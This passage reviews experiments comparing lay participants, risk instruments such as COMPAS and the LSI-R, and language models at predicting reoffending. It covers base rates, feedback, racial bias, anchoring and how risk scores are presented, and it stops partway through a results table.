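When predicting violent arrest for the same defendants, from the same kind of vignette, participants without feedback were right only 60% of the time, which means 400 errors per 1,000 predictions. Only about 110 in 1,000 defendants had a new violent arrest, so at most 110 of the errors were missed reoffenders and at least 290 were false alarms. Participants therefore predicted violence for at least 29% of defendants, even though they had repeatedly read that the base rate was 11%.

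Lin and colleagues found the same overestimation in both LSI-R groups. They had predicted it from base rate neglect, and that explanation fits. A participant who reads about a 23-year-old with four arrests bases the estimate on how much he seems like someone who would reoffend, and doesn't lower it nearly enough to account for the base rate of 11%.

The answer scale may have made this worse. Three of its six bands lay above 50%, but an average defendant in the violence task belonged in the lowest band, which was labeled as almost certain not to be arrested. Anyone who felt obliged to use the whole scale would have overpredicted badly. This habit would have mattered little in the original task, where about half the defendants were arrested again. Every group used this scale, so the two explanations can't be separated with these data.

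Feedback raised accuracy from 60% to 83%, recovering most of what had been lost. Of the 50 people in a participant's vignettes, typically five or six had a new violent arrest. A participant who predicted such an arrest 20 times would learn that most of those predictions were wrong and would start making fewer of them. Lin and colleagues observed this change over the rounds. Participants had not adjusted their answers enough after reading the base rate, but they did after seeing the outcomes case by case. Psychologists call a setting with quick and reliable outcomes a "kind" learning environment, and one where outcomes come late or never a "wicked" one.

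Participants with feedback learned how common arrest for a violent crime is, but whether they also got better at identifying who would be arrested is unknown. Lin and colleagues left the feedback groups out of their analysis of ranking because participants changed how they used the probability scale during the task. Someone might give a risky defendant 60% in round 5 and an equally risky one 30% in round 45, which would count as a difference in ranking in an AUC.

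A participant who answered "no" every time would have scored 89%, which is higher than the 83%. COMPAS and the logistic regression also scored 89%. Classification accuracy on this task shows that people overpredict, but it is not evidence that COMPAS can tell a violent reoffender from anyone else.

### Ranking people, and the use of extra facts

Accuracy is also too coarse a measure for the LSI-R groups. With base rates of 9% and 29%, very few people have an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no answer is "no" for nearly everyone. Learning that a probationer drinks heavily and has lost his job might justifiably raise his estimated risk from 8% to 25%. That increase matters a good deal to a probation office with limited staff, but the best yes-or-no answer is still "no". Enriched vignettes therefore barely improved the classification accuracy of either people or models.

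Participants without feedback ranked people less accurately than the LSI-R did, as measured by AUC, and Lin and colleagues found similar results for COMPAS in Broward. With short vignettes, participants did about as well as a logistic regression given the same few facts. With enriched vignettes, the regression improved but participants hardly did. These AUCs are averages over individual participants, so they aren't comparable to the 2018 crowd's 0.71, which pools the judgments of 20 people per defendant.

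Lin and colleagues also framed the comparison as a practical problem, in which an agency can supervise only half of a group and picks the half that a forecaster rates as riskiest. The table shows the share of eventual reoffenders who would be in that half when the forecasters have the enriched information.

| Forecaster | Southwestern probationers, base rate 9% | Midwestern group, base rate 29% |
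|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |
| Participants, no feedback | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 66% |

These figures are the percentages of reoffenders found, but they are easy to misread as accuracy rates. Science News' *AI can predict which criminals may break laws again better than humans* gave the figures for participants and the LSI-R without mentioning that each list held half the group, which makes 57% sound much better than it is.

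The gap between participants and the LSI-R is large among the probationers. Of every 100 who returned to jail or prison, supervision guided by participants' judgments would have covered 58, while supervision guided by the LSI-R would have covered 74. The LSI-R's lead is less certain in the midwestern group. About 90 of the 311 people reoffended, so a lead of five percentage points amounts to four or five people.

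The comparison slightly favours the algorithms. The vignettes reduced each LSI-R area to low, medium or high, while the instrument itself used the numerical ratings. The regression used only what participants could read, but Lin and colleagues had fitted it to the outcomes of everyone in the group except the person it was predicting. These participants had seen no outcomes. These advantages seem unlikely to account for the whole gap of 16 to 22 points among the probationers.

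People did about as well with ten more facts as without them, and the gap between them and the regression opened because the regression got better. Goel had suspected that the extra facts would make people less accurate, according to Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*. A regression weights each fact according to past outcomes and applies the same weights to everyone. A person has to guess how much a drinking problem matters next to a criminal record, then combine a dozen such guesses in their head, 50 times over. Many people probably rely on only two or three facts, and there is some evidence that judges do too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

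All the added facts came from an instrument that uses them to predict reoffending, so all of them were relevant. Lin and colleagues therefore regard even their enriched vignettes as structured help. Because participants never had to ignore irrelevant information, Holsinger's criticism of short vignettes has been only partly tested.

### What judges learn from experience

Dressel and Farid did not accept that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. Dressel told Scientific American that Mechanical Turk workers may have no experience of criminal justice, unlike people who make these predictions for a living. Farid thought Lin and colleagues had taken the feedback "a little too literally". Judges, prosecutors, parole boards and probation officers accumulate information about people over years and use it in their decisions, so fifty rounds of feedback would be a crude substitute for that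 experience.

Lin and colleagues had argued that judges may never find out what happens to the people they sentence or release on bail. If so, even a judge with a long career would learn few outcomes. Those outcomes would probably be skewed toward reoffending, because a defendant who offends again may return to the same courthouse, while one who stays out of trouble will not. This could easily lead judges to overestimate risk. Farid's argument is more convincing for probation officers, who follow the same people for months. But the participants in these experiments were all laypeople, so the results can't establish how much professional experience helps.

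Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could provide the missing feedback by having judges record their risk estimates and later telling them what share of the people they considered high risk reoffended. Based on the experiment, this would reduce overprediction, but Lin and colleagues doubt that it would improve judges' ranking of defendants by risk as much.

Dressel also objected that COMPAS, at around 65% accuracy, and the LSI-R, at around 70%, are too inaccurate for decisions that can put someone in jail. The 70% figure is a poor guide to whether the LSI-R is accurate enough, because answering "no" for everyone would be 71% accurate in the midwestern group. But the ranking figures still support her concern, since even the logistic regression, the best forecaster in the comparison, placed a fifth of the probationers who returned to custody in the half it rated as safer.

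### Race and the choice of defendants

Biswas, Kolczynska and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data*, changed the racial mix of both defendants and respondents. They drew a new sample of 1,000 defendants from the Broward file, half Black and half white, with almost the same base rate of reoffending in each half. Half the respondents were Black and half white, and none got feedback. Their predictions were less accurate than those in earlier surveys, but the error rates for Black and white defendants were much closer.

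Biswas and colleagues attribute their smaller racial gaps to both the balanced sample and the lack of feedback, but later data point to the sample. When Mallari and colleagues dropped the feedback but kept the 2018 defendants, workers who didn't know the defendants' race still had a false positive rate of 48.6% for Black defendants and 37.8% for white ones. Duan and colleagues used the balanced sample, and the gap in false positive rates was under half a point without feedback and under three points with it. Small gaps are expected in that sample because error rates depend on base rates, and its two groups reoffend almost equally often. The smaller gaps mostly reflect which defendants Biswas and colleagues chose, and they would not carry over to a court where the two groups have unequal rearrest rates.

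Respondents of both races tended to favour defendants of their own race, though only slightly. Duan and colleagues used these answers to pick out 17 defendants on whom Black and white respondents differed by at least 50 percentage points. With only ten respondents of each race per defendant, chance alone could produce a few gaps that wide, but it would not make all 17 favour respondents' own race, as they did. New participants, most of them white, then judged these cases and were much more likely to predict reoffending for the Black defendants, so a bias that is small on average can evidently be large in a few cases.

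Mallari and colleagues doubted that a single word in a paragraph was enough to bring race to mind, so they added photographs. They took faces from a research database, matched them to the defendants by age, race and sex, and told the 1,600 workers only afterwards that the pictures showed other people. A photograph alone made no difference. A photograph with the race label lowered the share of defendants whom workers expected to reoffend from 54.7% to 53.1%. The change came from women judging Black defendants, as the share they expected to reoffend fell from 63.3% to 59.2%. Accuracy did not change, because workers raised fewer false alarms but missed more reoffenders.

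Because Black and white defendants have different records, another 1,600 workers saw identical records under different races. Each worker read 20 profiles three times, once with a Black face and label, once with a white face and label, and once with neither, all mixed together. They predicted reoffending in 54.0% of the Black versions, 55.0% of the white versions and 53.4% of those without a race. The direction surprised the researchers, who had expected racial cues to count against Black defendants. The one-point difference is tiny, and online workers who notice that a study concerns race may well take care over their answers, so it would be rash to infer anything about judges from this result.

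When workers judged three versions of the same profile, their answers agreed only 75% of the time on average. Race shifted the totals by about a point, so most of the disagreement came from people answering the same question differently a few minutes later. This inconsistency, which a formula doesn't have, is plausibly part of the reason one worker is less accurate than 20.

### Language models as unaided forecasters

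Since 2024, researchers have given the same kind of task to large language models, which were not built to predict arrests. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on the 2018 question about the 1,000 Broward defendants.

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* reports that all three models predicted that more people would reoffend than did, by a wider margin than COMPAS or the crowd. Their accuracy was on average less than two points below COMPAS's, and their predictions were closer to the crowd's than to COMPAS's. The Broward file has been public since 2016, so some of it may have been in the models' training data.

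Small changes to the prompt had odd effects on the models' predictions. Adding a photograph raised accuracy, apparently regardless of what it showed. However, the researchers told the models to act as a judge only in those runs, so that instruction may account for some of the improvement. Telling a model to ignore race and treat discrimination as illegal could sharply reduce the number of people it predicted would reoffend.

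*AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) ran into the same problem with low base rates. It used an American survey of young people in which 28% had a new arrest within three years, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 72% of the time. When prompted to answer immediately, Sonnet 3.5 was right 43% of the time and o3-mini 49%. With 30 solved examples and an instruction to reason first, o3-mini rose to 70%, much as Lin's participants improved with feedback. GPT-4o mini stayed below 50%, and Haiku 3.5 reached 71% by answering "no" every time. These were small or older models, and a mock trial between copies of a model barely raised the best accuracy.

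*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a sentencing dataset in which a language model's predictions added no predictive value beyond the recorded facts about each defendant. Those facts, including prior history, barely predicted reoffending either, so the dataset was a poor test of predictive skill.

A more favourable result comes from Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*. They gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and compared the predictions with those of a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases and 91 administrative variables. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the trained model, without any training on arrest outcomes. With only 113 hearings, a modest lead could be luck, and GPT-5 had the hearing transcripts while the trained model had only the administrative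 record. Still, long transcripts are the sort of rich, untidy material that Lin and colleagues expected unaided people to handle badly. The reasons GPT-5 gave for its predictions did not reliably explain them, which would be a problem for a parole board that has to justify its decision to a prisoner.

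## Experiments that showed lay participants a risk score

Judges make the final decision, so an instrument's accuracy matters only as far as it changes what they do. In 2019 two teams tested this by giving laypeople a score or a computer's prediction. The first team, Ben Green and Yiling Chen of Harvard, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019) that people who saw a score predicted reoffending more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the score alone.

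### A pretrial score and 554 online workers

Green and Chen built their own risk score from US Department of Justice records of felony defendants arrested in large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. They kept the 47,141 Black and white defendants whom courts had released before trial. Of these, 29.8% broke the terms of release by missing a court date, being arrested again, or both. The model used boosted trees with five inputs: age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and earlier missed court dates. Green and Chen wanted a typical instrument rather than the best possible one, and their model's AUC of 0.67 was close to that of COMPAS and the PSA. The model was also well calibrated for both racial groups.

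They then picked 500 of these defendants and recruited workers on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. After attention and comprehension checks, 554 people remained. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants drawn at random from the 500 and estimated the chance of a violation, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The profiles gave the five facts the model used, plus race and gender, which the model did not use but a judge would know. The researchers randomly assigned 250 people to a control group and 304 to a treatment group. The treatment group's profiles had one extra sentence giving the model's estimate, rounded to the nearest 10%.

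Participants earned $2 plus up to 8 cents per prediction. The payment for each prediction was proportional to a Brier-type reward, which is one minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. For an estimate of 30%, the reward is 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if the defendant does not. The table gives the average rewards for participants and for two flat forecasts calculated from the 29.8% base rate.

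| Forecast | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% for every defendant | 0.750 |
| Control group, no score | 0.756 |
| Treatment group, score shown | 0.786 |
| 30% for every defendant | 0.791 |
| Model alone | 0.807 |

Seeing the score closed about 59% of the gap between unaided people and the model. This improvement is less impressive when compared with giving the same forecast for every profile. Without the score, participants barely beat a constant forecast of 50%, and with it they still did slightly worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

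With a 50% cut-off, false positive rates followed the same order: 17.7% for the control group, 14.8% for the treatment group and 10.1% for the model. The reward is a better basis for comparison, because the model's risk estimates never exceeded 60% and so were bound to produce few false positives.

About 24% of the treatment group earned more than the model's predictions would have on the same 25 defendants, and 64% earned less. With only 25 cases each, many of the 24% may have been lucky. In the exit survey, 156 people described how they had used the score. Half started from it and adjusted, and 37% made their own estimate first and then took the score into account. Both groups averaged 0.79. The ten who said they had copied the score averaged 0.81, and the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77. These last two groups are tiny, and participants chose their own strategies, but this order is what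 one would expect if most adjustments made the score worse.

### Measuring the influence of the score

Both groups judged the same 500 defendants, so Green and Chen could measure how far the score moved the estimates for each one. They defined its influence on the predictions about defendant j as

Iⱼ = (tⱼ − cⱼ) / (rⱼ − cⱼ)

Here tⱼ is the treatment group's average prediction, cⱼ is the control group's average prediction and rⱼ is the risk score. Suppose the control group's average for a defendant is 40%, the risk score is 20% and the treatment group's average is 28%. The treatment group's average is 12 points below the control group's, and the score is 20 points below it, so the score's influence is (28 − 40) / (20 − 40) = 0.6. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

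The measure is misleading when the control group's predictions are already close to the score. If the control group predicts 31%, the score is 30% and the treatment group predicts 33%, the influence is (33 − 31) / (30 − 31) = −2, even though the two groups differ by only two points. Green and Chen therefore left out the 112 defendants for whom the score and the control average were less than five points apart.

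For the remaining 388 defendants the average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment. Influence was about the same whether the score was above or below the unaided control group's estimate. Scores below that estimate moved participants' estimates more because the gap was larger. They lowered estimates by about 14 points, with an average gap of 25 points. Scores above it raised estimates by about 7 points, with an average gap of 11.

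An average of 0.61 could result from everyone moving 61% of the way to the score, or from 61% of people copying it while the rest ignored it. The actual pattern seems to be somewhere between the two. Participants matched the score exactly in 41% of predictions, went above it in 27% and below it in 32%. With only eleven possible answers, some of those matches would have occurred even if participants had ignored the score.

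### Judging their own accuracy and the model's

Green and Chen tested whether participants could tell when a risk score deserves trust, an ability that supporters of risk scores often attribute to judges, who make the final decision. At the end of the task, participants rated their confidence in their own predictions from 1 to 5, and those who were more confident had earned slightly less. Participants in the treatment group also rated the model's accuracy, but their ratings had no detectable relation to the model's average reward on each participant's 25 defendants, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. Ratings of the model's fairness also had no detectable relation to the gap between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Participants did have a fair idea of how heavily they had relied on the score.

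The result about the model's accuracy is weaker than it looks. The procedure Green and Chen describe did not include telling participants what the defendants went on to do. The model's accuracy varied between sets of 25 defendants largely by chance, and participants could not have noticed this without seeing the outcomes.

A later experiment supports this reading. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, had Mechanical Turk workers predict rearrest among people sentenced in Pennsylvania. In the first part, workers saw no risk score and learned the outcome after each case. Their estimates of their own accuracy correlated fairly well with their actual accuracy (0.49). In the second part, they saw a score but no outcomes, and the correlation was −0.05. They thought they were right 66% of the time, but they were right 57.5%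 of the time. This suggests that people without feedback have little basis for deciding when to trust themselves over a score.

### Estimates for Black and white defendants

Green and Chen's best-known finding, which they called "disparate interactions", is that people used the same score differently for Black and white defendants. It is based on two ratios that are easy to misread.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, describe participants as "25.9% more strongly influenced" to raise their predictions for Black defendants than for white defendants. This figure covers only defendants whose score was higher than the control group's average estimate, which gave participants a reason to raise theirs. Among these, the score's average influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, and 0.68 is 25.9% more than 0.54. The figure does not mean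 that 25.9% more people raised their predictions, or that estimates for Black defendants ended up 25.9% higher.

The second ratio, 36.4%, leaves out the control group. Participants who saw the score predicted a higher risk than the score did in 30.0% of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants, and 30.0 is 36.4% more than 22.0.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
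|---|---|---|
| Influence, where the score was above the control average | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Average rise in the estimate, same defendants | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Aided predictions above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Aided predictions equal to the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Aided predictions below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

The effects are small in percentage points. Where the score raised people's estimates, it raised them by 1.2 points more for Black defendants, a gap that would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Green and Chen got a firmer result by analyzing each prediction separately, but the predictions are not independent, because several people judged each defendant and each person judged 25. The gap in influence, 0.68 against 0.54, would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Where the score was below the control average, its influence did not differ by race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's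 review describes the effect as one on high-risk defendants, but the effect depended on whether the score exceeded people's own estimate, which a score of 40% can do.

The second ratio seems to reflect differences in criminal records more than race itself. Participants tended to estimate a higher risk than the score for defendants who were young, faced a violent charge, had more prior arrests and convictions, or had missed court before. Once Green and Chen controlled for these factors, the defendant's race had no significant effect on deviations from the score. Black defendants in the pool had an average of 4.2 prior arrests, compared with 2.4 for white defendants. The model had already used prior arrests, so a participant who sees a score of 40%, notices six prior arrests and answers 50% has counted them twice. If many participants do this, estimates rise more for whichever group has longer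 records. In the analysis of influence, however, race did matter, as did violent charges and prior convictions.

It is also unclear whether the score left Black defendants worse off than unaided judgment would have. Showing participants the score closed 58.7% of the gap in rewards between unaided people and the model for Black defendants, and 59.7% for white defendants. It also lowered false positive rates for both groups, although the rate among participants who saw the score was still 18.3% for Black defendants, about twice the 9.0% for white defendants. Since the model was calibrated for both groups, part of the difference in the score's influence reflects participants' excessive reluctance to raise their estimates for white defendants, which is still unequal treatment but differs from inflating the risk of Black defendants.

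Later experiments have had mixed results on this finding, so whether laypeople generally respond to a score differently by race is an open question. Green and Chen ran a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, in which they varied how they presented the score. They saw racial bias in how people used it under every condition. Fogliato and colleagues could not replicate the finding. On both of their measures, the score's influence was about the same for Black and white offenders, including where people's own estimates had been lower than the score. Several things could explain the difference, since their model used race as an input, their offenders all came from Pennsylvania, and their participants had first practised with feedback. Green and Chen's second experiment is a less independent check than the Pennsylvania study because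 it came from the same two researchers as the first and drew on the same federal records.

### Yes-or-no advice on Broward defendants

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) again used the Broward file and asked for yes-or-no answers. They showed 50 of the 1,000 defendants from the 2018 experiment to 103 Americans recruited on Prolific, a site similar to Mechanical Turk. The researchers had looked for people with jury experience, and about three quarters of the participants reported having some. For each defendant, participants read the same kind of vignette as in 2018, predicted whether the person would commit a crime within two years, and said how confident they were. They then saw a computer program's prediction and answered again. The instructions presented the task as help with bail decisions, but participants made only predictions and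 did not decide on release.

The program was a logistic regression that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained on the Broward data because the COMPAS formula is secret. Reports of this experiment sometimes wrongly imply that the program was COMPAS. Participants read that the program was "similar to" the one Broward judges use and that it was right for 68% of defendants, which was also its accuracy on these 50 defendants.

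The program's advice had little effect. Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6%), switching to the program's answer in 340 cases and away from it in 50. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, while the program's was 68%.

Telling participants that the advice is wrong a third of the time may have made them less willing to follow it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a court would present the advice in much the same way, since the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges who receive COMPAS scores must also get warnings about the tool's limits.

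They also concluded that advice to predict no reoffending had a stronger effect than advice to predict reoffending, and linked this to the presumption of innocence. Their counts of first answers suggest a simpler explanation.

| | Participant first said yes | Participant first said no |
|---|---|---|
| Program said yes (16 defendants) | 1,339 | 309 |
| Program said no (34 defendants) | 1,149 | 2,353 |

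Participants expected about 48% of the defendants to reoffend, which was the true rate, while the program predicted it for only 32%. Most disagreements were therefore cases in which only the participant predicted reoffending, so the advice had nearly four times as many chances to change a "yes" to a "no" as the reverse. After the advice, these cases fell from 1,149 to 939, or by 18%, while cases in which only the program predicted reoffending fell from 309 to 229, or by 26%. So participants who disagreed with the program were, if anything, more willing to switch to "yes" than to "no". Fogliato and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction. When workers' first answer differed from the one the score implied, they switched to it in 50% of cases if the score implied rearrest and in only 15% if it implied no rearrest.

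### Feedback and incentives

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then ran a second study to try to make people take more notice of the program. New participants learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, but this did not make them more likely to change their answers. It also made no difference whether the program was mostly right or mostly wrong in the first 20 cases, or whether its early advice was mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

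This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that feedback helped little when about half the defendants reoffended. Participants here already estimated the base rate correctly, so there was little for feedback to correct. But each version of the study had only 20 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect.

A third study tested different payment schemes, again with 20 people per condition. The table compares each scheme with the original 103 participants, who received a flat fee.

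| Payment | Answers changed after advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee only | 7.6% | 61.6% |
| Equal reward and penalty for right and wrong answers | 7.4% | 59.6% |
| Larger penalty for false positives | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| Larger penalty for false negatives | 8.6% | 58.4% |
| Weak incentive to follow the program | 13.8% | 61.3% |
| Strong incentive to follow the program | 15.5% | 64.5% |

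Paying people for correct predictions did not make them more accurate or more willing to use the advice. Penalizing one kind of error more than the other did change what they predicted before seeing any advice. Participants penalized more for false positives predicted reoffending 7 percentage points less often, and those penalized more for false negatives predicted it 11 points more often. Both groups made fewer errors of the kind that was penalized more but more of the other kind, and overall accuracy did not improve.

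People changed more answers only when they were paid for agreeing with the program. Two schemes did this, each paying £0.10 for matching the program, whether it was right or wrong. Under the strong version, a participant who disagreed with the program gained £0.20 if right and lost £0.50 if wrong, so disagreeing was worthwhile only for someone at least 86% sure of their answer. Under the weak version, the gain was £0.50 and the loss £0.20, so disagreeing was worthwhile for anyone more than 43% sure. Participants who still thought their own answer was more likely to be right therefore had no financial reason to switch under the weak version, yet people changed almost as many answers as under the strong one. Perhaps they took the mere mention of a reward for agreement as a sign that the program was worth following.

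The strong scheme also produced the highest accuracy, at 64.5%, though some of that gain may be due to chance in a group of 20. If a court penalized judges for departing from a score, their decisions would depend largely on the score, which would defeat the purpose of leaving the decision to a judge.

### Why advice that mostly agrees changes few answers

The figure of 7.6% makes the participants sound more stubborn than they were. Before they saw any advice, they already agreed with the program in 3,692 of 5,150 cases, or 71.7%. Advice that repeats a person's own answer gives no reason to change it. The program could only hope to change the other 1,458 answers, and participants gave way in 340 of those, or 23%. Roughly,

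share of answers moved to the advice = share of disagreements × share of disagreements conceded

which here is 28.3% × 23.3%, or 6.6%. The 50 switches away from the program make up the rest of the 7.6%. Even people who copied the program every time would have changed only 28% of their answers.

The same counts imply that participants would have been more accurate overall if they had adopted the program's answer whenever they disagreed with it. Across 5,150 answers, the program was right about 400 more times than the participants. When a participant and the program agree on a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong, so this whole lead must come from the 1,458 disagreements. The program must therefore have been right in about 930 of them, or 64%, and the participants in the other 36%. Always adopting the program's answer would also have replaced more than 500 right answers with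 wrong ones.

Participants showed no skill in choosing when to defer to the program. A rise of 1.4 points in accuracy means that about 231 of the 390 changes turned a wrong answer into a right one and about 159 did the reverse. The split would have been almost identical if they had picked at random which answers to change, with the same number of switches towards and away from the program. They departed from the program more often when the COMPAS score was near the middle of its range, but those cases are hard for everyone, and doubting the program's advice on them doesn't show that participants could predict better than it did.

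Advice can affect people's confidence even when it doesn't change their answers. After the advice, participants were about one point more confident, on a scale of 1 to 7, when the program had agreed with them than when it had not. Some of this extra confidence was justified, since participants were right in about 70% of the cases where the program agreed with them, compared with 60% overall.

Yes-or-no answers also hide changes in a participant's estimate that are too small to change the answer. A person who privately thinks the risk is 75%, sees that the program predicts "no" and lowers the estimate to 55% still answers "yes". Green and Chen's participants could record such a shift because they answered in percentages. This is probably one reason why the score had an influence of 0.61 in their experiment, while participants in the other experiment switched to the program's answer in less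 than a quarter of disagreements. Unlike the other experiment, Green and Chen's also showed the score from the start and did not ask for a first answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the effect of advice in both experiments as "modest", which is fair for the gains in accuracy, but Green and Chen's participants moved most of the way to the score.

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) built artificial advisers that were equally accurate but wrong about different cases. One kind erred on cases that most people also get wrong, while another erred only on cases that most people get right. The researchers tested the advisers on 596 people, using the tasks of predicting reoffending in Broward County, judging whether a face belonged to someone over 21, and predicting whether a speed dater wanted a second date.

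| | Errors like people's | Errors unlike people's |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the participant's first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Participant then switched to the advice | 43% | 26% |
| Net rise in agreement with the adviser | 10 points | 14 points |

When an adviser contradicted them, people were much less willing to believe the second adviser than the first. The second still changed more answers because it contradicted people more than twice as often. It also raised their accuracy slightly more.

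Participants saw outcomes for the first 25 cases, and this time they rated advisers that were right 84% of the time as clearly more accurate than advisers that were right 60% to 76% of the time. But they also rated the adviser that shared their mistakes as about 6 percentage points more accurate than the equally accurate one that did not.

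## Experiments that varied how the score was presented

Participants in the 2019 experiments moved their predictions towards the score but were still less accurate than the model that produced it. Several teams then tested whether a different presentation would help. They varied the number itself, when it appeared, the information around it and whether people judged alone. Many of these changes affected how closely people followed the score, but few made their predictions much more accurate.

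### False scores and anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a well-known demonstration from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a rigged wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The average answers were 25% and 45%. Researchers often express the effect as an anchoring index:

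anchoring index = (average answer after the high number − average answer after the low number) / (high number − low number)

For the wheel, the index is 20/55, or 36%. An index of 0% means the number had no effect, and an index of 100% means the answers differed by as much as the numbers did.

In 2019, Vaccaro and Waldo looked for the same effect with COMPAS scores. In their first experiment, which used real scores, they asked 225 Mechanical Turk workers, in three groups of 75, to judge 40 Broward defendants. Workers who saw no score were right 54.2% of the time, those who saw the COMPAS score 51.0%, and those who saw the score with a warning about possible racial bias 53.5%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Seeing the scores did not make the workers more accurate, even though COMPAS itself is right about 65% of the time.

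In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo falsified the COMPAS scores, subtracting three points for one group of participants and adding three for another, while keeping all scores between 0 and 10. Participants then gave their own ratings, which averaged 3.88 in the low group and 5.96 in the high group.

Vaccaro and Waldo describe the low group's ratings as 42.3% lower, which is the gap divided by the midpoint of the two averages. The usual calculation gives 35%. They also report an average anchoring index of 57%, which looks high. The two false scores were six points apart for defendants in the middle of the scale and three to five points apart near its ends. If the 40 defendants had a typical spread of COMPAS scores, the 2.08-point gap in ratings implies an index of about 40%.

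By either figure, the false scores had a large influence, but this is not clear evidence of anchoring as a bias. The number on a spun wheel is irrelevant to a question about the United Nations, whereas a COMPAS score is real evidence about a defendant. Participants had no reason to suspect that these scores were false, and someone who trusts the tool should move towards its score. The practical implication is more worrying, because participants corrected for only part of a three-point error even though they could read each defendant's record.

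The two experiments are compatible, because a false score can move a rating from 4 to 6 without changing many yes-or-no answers.

### Seeing the score before or after a first answer

Varying when people see the score is a better test of anchoring, because the score itself can stay the same. If people anchor on the score, the final predictions of those who see it immediately should be closer to it than those of people who first make their own prediction. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 531 Mechanical Turk workers and a model that was right about 66% of the time.

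Each worker judged 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania, giving both a percentage risk of rearrest within three years and a yes-or-no prediction. The first 14 were practice cases without a score. For the next 25, 260 workers saw the model's percentage together with the profile, while the other 271 answered first, then saw the percentage and could revise. In the last case, everyone saw the score with the profile, and there was no notable difference between the groups.

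| | Score shown at once | Score shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the score before seeing it | not measured | 18.8 points |
| Average distance from the score in the final estimate | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Final yes-or-no answers that differed from the model's | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Accuracy of final yes-or-no answers | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Estimates that workers said they had revised because of the score | 36% | 59% |

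Workers who gave their own estimate before seeing the score ended up closer to it than workers who saw the score first, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts. Accuracy was the same in both groups. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down a first estimate made people more aware of the score's influence. Workers may also have taken the second request for an answer as an invitation to change their first one.

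*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) later calculated what an ideally rational person would earn in each of the two conditions. These benchmarks differed, so similar results might hide differences in how well people used the score. The workers may also have made little effort. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed an attention check, and the median time per judgment among those who remained was 10 seconds.

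Fogliato's result is consistent with the experiment that used false scores. Workers who answered first still moved their estimates, on average, 37% of the way to the model's percentage once they saw it. The evidence supports the claim that people move their estimates towards a score they are shown, but in Fogliato's experiment, seeing the score before answering did not increase this effect.

The same workers seemed much less responsive to the score in their yes-or-no answers. They changed only 10.2% of these answers after seeing it, and their agreement with the model's implied prediction rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. The model's percentage was below 50% for about 70% of the people they judged, which implies a prediction of no rearrest, but the survey did not explain this.

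Many workers did not use 50% as the cutoff for predicting rearrest. When they estimated the chance of rearrest at below 50%, they still predicted it 26% of the time. Only a third of workers always answered "yes" above 50% and "no" below it. Overall, workers predicted rearrest for 59% of the people they judged, but only 42% were rearrested. Answering "no" for everyone would have been right slightly more often than the workers were.

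Lin and colleagues collected only percentages and counted anything above 50% as a "yes". When Fogliato and colleagues converted their own workers' estimates in the same way, accuracy was almost the same as for the workers' yes-or-no answers, but the false positive rate fell from 49.2% to 40.8% and the false negative rate rose from 32.0% to 40.4%. An experimenter who asks for percentages can therefore find fewer false positives, and more reliance on the score, than one who asks the same people for yes-or-no answers.

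### Six ways to present a model

In March 2019, Green and Chen ran a larger experiment on presentation. It used the same answer scale and squared-error reward as their first experiment. 1,156 people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of pretrial release, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default on loans from the American company Lending Club. Each person judged 40 cases from a pool of 300. The lending task tested whether the results were specific to criminal justice.

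Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. The table shows average rewards and includes a forecast that assigns the same risk to everyone in a pool, calculated from the share of violations (32.3%) or defaults (26.0%) in that pool.

| Condition | What participants saw | Pretrial | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Plain score | Profile and the model's percentage | 0.774 | 0.802 |
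| Default | Plain score, with the model's answer already filled in | Similar to plain score | Similar to plain score |
| Update | Profile first, then the score and a chance to revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
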